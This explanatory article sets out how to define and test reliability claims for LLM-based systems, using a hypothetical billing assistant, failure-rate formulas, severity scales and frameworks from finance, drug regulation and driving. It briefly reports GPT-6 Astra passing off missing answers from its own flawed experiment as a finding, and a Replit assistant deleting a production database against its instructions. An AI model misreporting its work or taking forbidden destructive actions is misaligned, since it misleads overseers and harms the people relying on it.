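# Stating and verifying that an AI system is reliable enough for a given task in a given environment

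## Why a benchmark score does not show reliability in use

A reliability claim about an AI system is a statement, made with a given level of confidence, that a particular system will fail at no more than a given rate on a given task under given conditions. A developer may need one before releasing a product, and a buyer may need one before offering that product to customers. This kind of claim comes from reliability engineering, the field of estimating how often machines and programs fail in use. It is harder to make about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, because they generate text by random sampling, so the same request can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next, and because people use them for a very wide range of tasks.

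Most public evidence about LLMs comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it works well for ranking models or detecting when a new version is worse. It does not show whether a system will fail one customer in fifty next month. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability depends on the model, its users and the conditions of use, so two groups can use the same highly ranked model and see different failure rates.

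### The same model on different work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. Epoch also tried six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

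*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives scores from an October round with slightly older models. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both satisfied an average of 65% of the rubric items, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs had a human submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget (the cap on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models under study. Yet Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Fable 5.1 was therefore good enough to use for basic charts but not for related tasks that stayed in the set, and a buyer could not have learned this from the index or the 65% average.

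A model with a higher overall index score can still score lower on a particular kind of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at the company's internal use of coding agents, which are LLMs that use tools to work through a task. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October these agents succeeded without human help on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports both figures, and also that unaided success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in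 October. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they hand to the agents, so some unknown part of that rise may come from different work rather than better agents.

### From demands to a failure rate

Reliability engineers deal with this by including the mix of work in the definition of reliability. The international standard vocabulary that Zhao cites defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. Each of those phrases has to be made specific before anyone can put a number on reliability.

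A hypothetical assistant, adapted from Zhao's illustration, answers customers' questions about billing disputes. It reads a restricted account summary and the company's policy documents. It can recommend that a person take over, but it cannot change the account.

A *demand* is one unit of use that can succeed or fail. For this assistant, a demand is one whole conversation, from the customer's complaint to an answer, a handover or the customer giving up. A *failure* is a demand on which the system does not provide the service that the claim requires. The claim has to specify what counts as a failure. Materially wrong billing advice surely would, and an awkward phrase probably would not. The *oracle* is the procedure, human or automatic, used to decide whether an outcome was a failure. The oracle can be wrong. For example, a reviewer who skims a transcript may pass advice that costs the customer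 money. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which human participants overlooked some of the models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

The *operational design domain* (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the billing assistant, it might be English-language conversations about charges from the past year on consumer accounts. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the different kinds of demand in actual use. A buyer can learn from the ODD that foreign-currency disputes are in scope, but needs the operational profile to know whether they make up 5% of conversations or 30%. Estimating those shares from records is a separate task.

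With these pieces the failure rate is a weighted sum. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the next demand is $x$. For a program that always responds to $x$ in the same way, let $F(x)$ be 1 if that response is a failure and 0 if it is not. Then

$$r = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x).$$

Zhao gives this formula for safety functions in industrial plant, where a failure means a dangerous one and $r$ is the probability of dangerous failure on demand. An LLM needs one change. Since it may handle $x$ correctly on one occasion and badly on the next, the 0 or 1 gives way to a probability $p(x)$ that a run on demand $x$ ends in failure:

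$$r = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x).$$

The old formula is the special case in which every $p(x)$ is 0 or 1.

Here are hypothetical numbers for two assistants and two companies, with billing disputes sorted into three kinds.

| Kind of dispute | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 | Assistant A fails | Assistant B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 70% | 40% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Refund that has not arrived | 25% | 30% | 2% | 3% |
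| Foreign-currency charge | 5% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

At company 1, assistant A's failure rate is 0.70 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.85%, and assistant B's is 3.15%. At company 2, A fails in 6.8% of conversations and B in 3.9%, so B is more reliable there. A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of dispute would score A at 92.5% and B at 96%. If both companies followed that ranking, they would choose B, which is the more reliable assistant for company 2 but the less reliable one for company 1, even though nothing is wrong with the benchmark.

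Real test results show a similar effect. Zhao describes HIP-LLM, a framework by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Its evaluation included two reading-comprehension sets on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% and 55.2%. A plain weighted average predicts 87.3% correct if nine in ten questions resemble the easier set, and 58.8% if nine in ten resemble the harder one. The framework's calculation is more elaborate, but the reliability it inferred also changed substantially when only the assumed mix changed. The mixes were illustrative, and nobody had measured them in use.

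HIP-LLM defines reliability over a run of future tasks, which is often what a buyer cares about. If tasks are drawn independently from the same profile, the chance of completing $n$ in a row without failure is $(1-r)^n$. At company 1, Assistant A's failure rate of 1.85% gives it only about a 15% chance of getting through 100 conversations without a failure.

### Two sources of chance

In the formula, the probability $P(x)$ reflects which customer arrives with which problem, and the probability $p(x)$ reflects what happens after that, mainly which words the model samples.

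Two more hypothetical assistants each have a failure rate of 2%. The first always fails on a particular 2% of disputes and never on the rest, while the second has a 2% chance of failing on any dispute. Both have the same $r$, but customers could notice the difference when they retry. A customer whose dispute the first assistant gets wrong will get a bad answer on every retry. With the second, a retry fails only 2% of the time if the runs are independent. An engineer would also treat them differently, because the first has a reproducible weakness to find, while the second's failures are not tied to particular disputes.

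The split is exact. The outcome of a random demand (1 for failure, 0 for success) has variance $r(1-r)$, and this separates into two parts:

$$r(1-r) = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x)\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr) + \sum_x P(x)\bigl(p(x)-r\bigr)^2.$$

The sum on the left comes from sampling within a demand, and the sum on the right from differences between demands. The sampling part is zero for the assistant that always fails on the same disputes, and the part from differences between demands is zero for the one with a uniform 2% failure rate. Most real systems presumably fall between these two. Running one test conversation a hundred times estimates its $p(x)$ very precisely but provides almost no information about $p(x)$ for other demands.

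This is also why making the model more predictable does not solve the problem. A developer can set an LLM to always pick the most likely next word, which reduces the randomness from sampling but does not affect which dispute comes in next. Engineers needed probability for deterministic software too because, as Zhao explains, an assessor does not know which inputs will arrive or which inputs trigger failures. The second uncertainty is more a matter of ignorance than of chance. Testing reduces it, and the "stated confidence" in a reliability claim accounts for what remains.

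The boundary between the two sources of chance depends on how finely the profile divides the demands. If "duplicate charge" is a single entry, the customer's wording, spelling and choice of attachment all vary within it, and they can matter a lot. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small and now old model, by up to 76 percentage points. This shows how sensitive a model can be to format, but not how often real users would hit the bad formats, which the failure rate also depends on.

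### Debug testing and acceptance testing

*Debug testing* uses difficult or suspicious cases to find faults. *Acceptance testing* uses representative demands to decide whether a reliability claim is supported. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to the driving exam, where the examiner wants to see something like ordinary driving. A good debug suite for the billing assistant would be full of foreign-currency disputes with contradictory receipts. The assistant might fail 40% of these cases, but that figure would not predict its failure rate next month, because the tester chose the cases for being hard.

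Fixing many faults can also improve reliability very little, so the number of bugs fixed can be a misleading measure of progress. The classic evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed belonged to a class that surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. People see such faults only because many copies of a product run at once, and across 5,000 installations such a fault would surface about once a year. Zhao illustrates the effect with a hypothetical calculation that assumes failure rates add up. Each 5,000-year fault contributes 1/5,000 of a failure per year, so removing 100 of them lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year. Removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

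In an LLM, the nearest equivalent to a faulty line of code is a kind of demand with a high $p(x)$. Fixing it likewise raises reliability by the drop in $p(x)$ multiplied by $P(x)$. Eliminating all of assistant A's foreign-currency failures would add one percentage point to company 1's reliability and six to company 2's, provided the fix changed nothing else. Retraining a model or rewriting its instructions may change how it handles other demands too.

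Zhao places difficult, curated benchmarks closer to debug testing than to acceptance testing, and this seems right for most of the well-known ones. Such a benchmark can still help estimate reliability in use. A tester who ran the equal-parts benchmark on assistant A could multiply each kind's measured failure rate by its share at company 1 and add the results to get the 1.85%. This works only if the cases within each kind resemble those that customers bring and the test includes every kind in the claim. If it includes no disputes, for example, reweighting cannot show how often the assistant fails on them. The benchmark also has to count the same things as failures as the claim does, and the tester has to run it on the whole product, including its instructions, document search and filters, because those affect $p(x)$.

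How strong the evidence must be also depends on the use. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) argues that context determines which properties of a system matter and how much confidence each one needs. Shaw also argues that the required confidence should rise as failures become more serious and people become less likely to catch them. If the billing assistant gained the power to issue refunds, a company should want better evidence about it, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

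Reliability differs from safety and security. In Zhao's usage, safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. An assistant that hands every dispute to a human may harm nobody but still be unreliable under a claim that counts needless handovers as failures. Another might be highly reliable, failing only once in 100,000 conversations, and still be unsafe because that one failure discloses a customer's private account details. The reliability formula also fits security poorly, because $P(x)$ describes ordinary customer use, whereas an attacker who finds a demand with a high $p(x)$ can send it repeatedly. A security claim therefore needs its own adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

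## Writing the claim part by part

"Our assistant handles billing disputes reliably" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. IEEE's *Adoption of ISO/IEC 15026-2:2011* (2011), a standard for structured arguments about a system's properties, requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a defined property, on the uncertainty about that value and on the conditions in which the claim applies. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) has replaced that edition, but the list is still a good check on whether a claim is complete.

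A precisely worded claim can still leave the hard decisions open. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers the US Defense Department one top-level claim for every AI system, which is that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. That generality is reasonable for a framework that has to cover both logistics software and drones, but a company buying a billing assistant still has to define the scope, the intended outcomes and the risks it will not accept.

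Zhao gives an illustrative claim that makes most of these decisions. Here is a version for the billing assistant, in which all the dates and numbers are hypothetical:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, release 1.4 of the billing assistant will fail seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations with consumer-account customers who write in English about charges from the past year. The company will accept this claim only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious-failure rate is below 2.5%.

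An upper confidence bound is a limit computed from test results. If the test were repeated many times, a 95% bound would be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The failure rate seen in testing therefore has to be below 2.5% by a margin that depends on the number of tests.

For each part of the claim, the table shows a vague wording, a more precise one, and a dispute that the precise wording would prevent. The details are again hypothetical.

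| Part | Vague wording | Repair | Dispute prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | "The billing assistant" | Release 1.4, with a list of its model version, settings, instructions, tools, document search, filters and permissions | The supplier changes a setting and argues that the model is still the one the buyer tested |
| Users | "Our customers" | Consumer-account customers, in the mix recorded from July to September 2026 | The buyer adds business accounts and blames the supplier for the extra failures |
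| Demand | "An interaction" | One conversation, with a stated start, end and reset | The supplier counts every reply separately and reports a much lower rate |
| Failure | "A bad answer" | Grade 3 or 4 on a written severity scale | A reviewer dismisses advice that cost a customer $40 as a slip |
| Maximum rate | "Rarely fails" | Fewer than 2.5% of conversations | The buyer had 1% in mind and the supplier 5% |
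| Confidence | "Testing confirmed it" | 95% upper confidence bound below 2.5% | The supplier offers 40 clean conversations as proof |
| Exclusions | "In normal use" | No suspected fraud, no charges over a year old, no languages other than English | The supplier calls each failed conversation abnormal afterwards |
| Validity window | "Proven reliable" | Until 31 March 2027, or an earlier change on an agreed list | The buyer relies on an old test after rewriting its refund policy |

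### The system and the exclusions

A model's name identifies only part of a product. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The first lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers. The second had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third added a line to the system prompt (the product's standing instructions) that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with that line, but it later lowered performance by 3% on one test in a broader set. A claim that identified the product only as "Claude Opus 4.6" would have read the same before and after all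 three changes.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) ties evidence to the exact configuration in use. It calls for developers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever the change affects. A buyer that rents a model from a supplier may be unable to keep all of these fixed, but it should at least require notice of changes.

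Exclusions need as much care, because they can make a weak system look good. Excluding foreign-currency charges, which make up 30% of disputes at company 2, would cut the hypothetical assistant A's failure rate there from 6.8% to 1.1% without improving the assistant. An exclusion can still be sensible, but the claim should state what share of demands it removes and what the assistant must do when it receives an excluded demand. The billing assistant, for example, would hand the customer to a person. Whoever decides which test conversations are in scope should see only the customer's request, because seeing how the assistant did may tempt them to exclude its failures.

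### Where a conversation starts and ends

The billing conversation starts with a customer's first message about a charge. It ends when the customer accepts an answer, is silent for 24 hours, or has sent 20 messages, or when the assistant hands over to a person. These limits are hypothetical, but a tester needs limits like them to know when to score the outcome.

Customers may also come back about the same dispute. If each return counted as a new conversation, a dispute that took three attempts to resolve could add two failures and one success to the record. Intercom charges for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. A test has to end at some point, so the billing claim could set a limit and treat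 a return within seven days as part of the original conversation.

The reset is what happens between conversations. Electropedia's *reliability*, an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, notes that an item is usually assumed to be in working order at the start of the interval over which its reliability is stated. An assistant that carried over notes from earlier customers might not start the next conversation in working order. The claim therefore requires the assistant to start each conversation with no memory of any other, in testing and in use.

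### Handovers, refusals and customers who leave

The severity scale for the billing assistant has four grades. Grade 1 is awkward wording, and grade 2 is a failure that mainly wastes the customer's time. Grade 3 is materially wrong advice, or telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it is not. Grade 4 is disclosure of private account details. "Materially wrong" also needs a definition, such as advice that would cost the customer at least $10 or make them miss a deadline if they followed it.

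Some conversations end without a clear right or wrong answer. Clinical researchers have a similar problem when a patient stops taking the drug or dies during a trial. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) explains that the international guideline ICH E9(R1) makes how to handle such events part of the definition of what a trial estimates. Several of the guideline's strategies also work when a customer stops replying. A company could find out how the dispute eventually ended, count every departure as a failure, or judge only what the assistant wrote before the customer left.

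A company should not simply drop these conversations from the test. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) criticises a similar step in trials, where researchers stop counting a patient's data once the patient stops treatment. This step assumes, implausibly, that people who stop and people who continue would have had the same outcomes. Customers who walk away probably got worse answers than customers who stay.

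Companies that sell support agents disagree about how to count customers who go silent after an answer. If a customer gets an answer from Intercom's agent, Fin, and leaves without asking for more help, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" and charges $0.99. This can include a frustrated customer, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over the conversation. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has an LLM read the conversation. If the LLM judges that the customer's request was not satisfactorily resolved, Zendesk does not count the conversation against the buyer's allowance. So when a customer gets a wrong answer and goes silent, Intercom could count it as a success and charge for it, while Zendesk might not.

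These definitions can confuse even the company that writes them. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer posting as bosbeest objected that Intercom assumed a conversation was resolved even after a member of staff had stepped in. Intercom had told an event audience in May 2025 that a staff reply would stop a conversation from counting as resolved. It then corrected itself, saying that the count depends on whether the customer asks for further help.

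The billing claim settles these endings in advance:

| Ending | Success | Grade 2 failure | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover to a person | The dispute needed a person | The assistant could have answered | The assistant gave materially wrong advice first |
| Refusal | The request was outside the assistant's job | The request was within its job | The refusal wrongly told the customer that they could not dispute the charge |
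| Customer leaves | The customer already had an adequate answer | The customer had no adequate answer | The assistant had given materially wrong advice |

Pan and colleagues likewise count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and abstains or asks for human review. But a supplier could pass the 2.5% test with an assistant that handed over every conversation immediately, because it would never fail seriously. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, deals with this problem by dividing safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions. The billing claim similarly needs a second limit, perhaps that grade 2 failures occur in no more than 10% of conversations.

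### From tolerated harm to a maximum rate

The 2.5% limit should come from what the company can tolerate. Suppose that the assistant handles $N$ conversations a month, that human review catches a share $c$ of serious failures before they do damage, and that the company can tolerate $L$ uncaught serious failures a month. The failure rate $r$ then has to satisfy

$$N\,r\,(1-c) \le L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \frac{L}{N(1-c)}.$$

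If a system handles 10,000 conversations, review catches half of its serious failures, and 125 uncaught failures are tolerable, the highest acceptable rate of serious failures is 125 / (10,000 × 0.5), or 2.5%. The figure of 125 also needs a justification. For example, a company that budgets $10,000 a month for uncaught failures, at an average cost of $80 each, could afford 125.

The assumption about review is the weakest part of this calculation. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If billing reviewers also caught 44%, 140 serious failures would get through each month at the 2.5% limit, and the limit would have to fall to 2.2%. With no effective review, 250 would get through and the limit would have to be 1.25%.

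Reviewers may also notice an error without stopping it. The *EduPanel* experts revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more often than when it was right (17%). If review stopped only a fifth of serious billing failures, the limit would be about 1.6%. Rating videos is a different job from checking billing advice, so none of these percentages carries over directly. But the company can plant errors in billing conversations and count how many its own reviewers correct in time, since a customer may act on bad advice within minutes.

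The limit also depends on volume. At 20,000 conversations a month it would halve to 1.25%, so the claim should include the assumed volume. It should also specify that failures are counted before review. Otherwise, a supplier could report the lower rate left after the buyer's own staff have caught half the failures.

The 125 is an average, so an assistant that failed in exactly 2.5% of conversations would exceed it in roughly half of all months. Staying within 125 in about 95% of months would require a failure rate of around 2.2%, assuming that failures are independent and review still catches half of them.

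### Per conversation, per hour or per mission

A supplier may report failures in a different unit from the one in the claim. If a conversation contains five replies and they fail independently, a serious-failure rate of 0.5% per reply means that the chance of at least one serious failure per conversation is $1 - 0.995^5$, or about 2.5%. The two rates describe the same performance, although the first sounds five times better. Electropedia's entry for *reliability of an item* allows the interval in a reliability statement to be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, provided that the units are clear.

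Suppose the billing assistant has a serious-failure rate of 1.8% per conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance of 50 in a row without a serious failure is $0.982^{50}$, or about 40%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a failure rate of about 0.2%. These figures depend heavily on independence. If the assistant always failed seriously for 1.8% of customers and never for the rest, the average rate would be the same, but a randomly chosen customer would have a 98.2% chance of 50 conversations without a serious failure.

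Converting a failure rate per conversation to a rate per hour requires the volume of use. At 10,000 conversations in a 30-day month, a 1.8% rate means 180 serious failures, or one every four hours on average. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of no failures in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Here $\lambda = 1/4$, so the chance for an eight-hour shift is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Customers do not arrive evenly, so a busy afternoon would have more failures per hour even if the rate per conversation stayed the same.

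A rate per conversation therefore suits the billing assistant, whose customers arrive with separate requests. A rate per hour suits a system that runs continuously, such as fraud monitoring on a payment network. A rate per mission suits work that a single failure can spoil, such as an agent moving a company's accounts to new software in 50 linked steps. The buyer of that agent should ask for tests of the whole move, because multiplying the success rates of single steps could give an estimate that is too low or too high. The agent may repair an early mistake or build on it.

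### Hard limits on particular acts

A 2.5% limit permits up to 250 serious failures in 10,000 conversations, and all 250 could be disclosures of customers' private details. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. Weighting failures by severity helps only partly. The paper's separate safety score gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so avoiding four low-severity violations makes up for one high-severity violation. The paper treats any worsening of the safety measures as a violation of a hard constraint, whatever the overall score.

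The billing claim should likewise set separate limits on a few acts, including disclosing private details and making any change to an account. One confirmed disclosure in testing would be enough to reject the release, however low the average failure rate. These limits should also apply to successful conversations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* uses the term "unsafe success" for completing a task by breaking a rule. An assistant that settled a dispute by reading another customer's records would be an example.

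Where possible, the company should make the act impossible. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit assistant that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. The billing assistant has no permission to change accounts, which is much better protection than an instruction not to. Permissions can also restrict it to the logged-in customer's account summary, but they cannot stop it from reading that summary to a thief who has the customer's password. The company needs a separate maximum rate for that kind of disclosure, far below 2.5%, and much more evidence than an ordinary acceptance test provides.

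## Claim formats already used in finance, medicine, transport and law

A company writing a claim like the billing assistant's can borrow from formats that already tie a system to a context. These formats differ in who specifies the context, who checks it, and what happens when someone uses the system outside it. None sets a maximum failure rate like the billing claim's 2.5%, so the company has to choose that number itself.

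### A gap in the US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore wouldn't cover the billing assistant, which is built on an LLM, even if a large US bank ran it. The regulators expect banks to choose controls for such systems through their ordinary risk management.

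The guidance is not enforceable even for the statistical models it covers, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It includes sensible advice about context. For example, a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis and review its controls. A bank could also follow this advice for an LLM.

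The exclusion may not last. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators expected to ask for public input on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

A group led by MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, wants to fill this gap. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each AI agent that a financial institution uses. The group circulated the paper for comment as a working draft, dated September 2026. Hsu, as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, once led one of the three agencies that issued SR 26-2.

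A Profile describes one deployment, so two banks that use the same product need two Profiles. Its scope is

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C),$$

where $D$ is the deployment, $T$ is how much the agent does without a person (its autonomy tier), $O$ is its ODD, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the actions it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of safeguards around it (its control envelope). The two sets of actions count as one axis, which makes four axes in total. The claim is that the agent works reliably within these limits. The table applies the axes to the billing assistant, with hypothetical entries.

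| Axis | What the institution states | Entry for the billing assistant | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | A tier from T0 (only reads or suggests) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) | T3: handles the whole conversation and asks for a person when unsure | Staff do not pick up its handovers in time |
| ODD | Use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Disputes in English about consumer charges from the past year | It carries on after a customer reports suspected fraud |
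| Actions | Permitted and prohibited classes, from a list of 12 | May read, analyse, recommend and write to customers; may not change accounts or move money | Its login allows it to change accounts |
| Control envelope | Safeguards, from a catalogue of 55 | Access only to the logged-in customer's summary; a log of every step | A safeguard is in the documents but not in the running system |

The 12 classes of action range from reading data to creating other agents, ordered roughly by how hard the results are to undo. The billing assistant cannot change an account, but it can write to customers, which probably counts as "external communication", a class that Hsu and colleagues rate as hard to reverse.

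The tier depends on what people do as well as on the settings. At T2, a person approves every material action. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the deployment as T3, whatever its settings. They suggest testing reviewers with harmless but incorrect proposals, much like planting errors in billing conversations. They also argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested way of stopping safely may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive person.

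A Profile also records *floors*, pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. One example would be the billing claim's rule that one confirmed disclosure is enough to reject a release. An *invalidation list* records which changes void the Profile and which need only partial retesting. Changes that would ordinarily void it include adding a more consequential type of action, removing a critical safeguard, and changing the model in a way that could alter the behaviour the institution tested. In one of the draft's illustrations, a supplier releases a new model version for a bank's payments agent, and the agent's Profile is suspended until the bank retests the agent.

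The evidence behind a Profile can reach one of three levels:

- **Level 1, Asserted:** the institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, without running any tests.
- **Level 2, Validated:** the institution tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, Verified:** a qualified independent assessor runs the tests there and signs the report.

Each axis gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline:

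$$L_{\text{headline}} = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}.$$

If an assessor had verified the billing assistant's tier, ODD and actions, but its safeguards existed only on paper, its headline would be Level 1. This rule stops a company from using an audit of an agent's permissions to imply that its safeguards were tested too. A separate label marks results from a shared benchmark environment, which allow comparisons between institutions but do not raise the level.

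The levels mainly show who did the testing, not how much was done, so a Level 3 Profile could rest on 50 test conversations and a Level 2 Profile on 2,000. Hsu and colleagues list the number of repetitions as an open research question. They also allow a Level 2 Profile to claim only "No critical control failure under the conditions we tested", which is much weaker than an upper bound on the failure rate.

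### A coding agent with a one-month claim

The draft's example is a hypothetical coding agent at tier T2 that works only on a bank's internal software. It may read code, run tests, draft changes and submit them for review as pull requests. It may not merge or deploy code, change access controls or read secrets such as passwords. A person must approve every merge, the agent's access to the code is as narrow as possible, and a log records everything the agent does.

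Suppose an engineer asks this agent to fix a bug in the code that decides who can log in. Changes to access control are outside the claim, so the agent should refuse or ask for help. If it drafts the fix anyway, it has failed to detect the boundary of its ODD, even if the code is correct and a reviewer would have caught any mistake.

The example has three minimum requirements. The agent must not attempt a catastrophic action during the test run, it must detect the boundaries of its ODD often enough to pass a "mandatory threshold", and it must not leave its tools in an unrecoverable state. The example doesn't specify the threshold's value or the length of the test run.

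None of the three floors requires the code to work, so an agent that opened 100 useless pull requests could meet all three. This is because Hsu and colleagues define agent reliability mainly as staying within intended limits. The Profile can include other results, such as how often the agent completes its tasks, but a bank that wants useful code would need to add a floor for that.

The claim expires after one month, or earlier if the model, tools or safeguards change materially. Hsu and colleagues describe this window as "keyed to change rather than to the calendar", but an agent that never changed would still need a new Profile every month. A fixed limit makes sense, because engineers may gradually give the agent different work without anyone recording a change. But the draft does not explain why the limit should be one month, and it would be impractical for the bank to repeat a three-week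 test every month.

The Profile remains a proposal, and nobody has tested whether it predicts incidents. The draft lists this as an open question, along with how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent. Its modest first milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words. Agents that staff assemble on an open platform raise further problems, so the draft proposes a separate Profile of the platform.

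### Context of use in drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how far to trust AI-generated evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps. A company:

1. defines the question that the model will help to answer;
2. defines the *context of use*, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering it;
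3. assesses the risk;
4. plans how to show that the model is credible;
5. carries out the plan;
6. documents the results and any departures from the plan;
7. decides whether the model is adequate for that context.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs that choice, and a mistake could be life-threatening, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake could be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's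 influence, and FDA rates the risk as medium.

The billing assistant's influence is high because customers usually have only its answer to rely on. The company could reduce that influence by having staff approve each answer before the customer sees it, but this would help only if the staff caught enough mistakes. So FDA wants companies to test the person and the model together when both are part of the decision.

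The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate and for stricter criteria when the risk is higher, but it does not set a pass mark. If the evidence is too weak, a company can base the decision partly on other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change its modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use. The buyer of a billing assistant could also use these options. For example, an assistant that fails a test covering all types of dispute might still be reliable enough to handle duplicate charges.

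The guidance is a non-binding draft. Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, notes that it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. FDA's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, also describes it as a draft. Henderson adds that makers of AI-enabled medical devices can agree on certain future updates with FDA in advance, but drug companies have no equivalent formal route.

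### Operating conditions for automated driving

SAE J3016, an industry standard for automated driving, defines a system's level of automation separately from its operational design domain (ODD). The level, from 0 to 5, describes how the system and the driver share the driving. The ODD is the set of conditions the system is designed to work in, such as road type, weather and time of day. "Level 3" on its own is therefore an incomplete claim, because a Level 3 car might drive itself on a dry motorway but not on a city street in snow.

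Two other standards build on this idea. ISO 34503, first published in 2023, gives manufacturers a common structure for describing an ODD. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its ODD. Some regulators also limit what a manufacturer may include in the ODD. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, the manufacturer chooses the operating conditions within boundaries set by the regulation.

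These standards cover in detail what happens at the edge of the ODD. A Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over, while a Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe state by itself. Hsu and colleagues based their autonomy tiers partly on this scheme. They also cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system become slow to step in, which is a reason to test handovers as well as the system itself.

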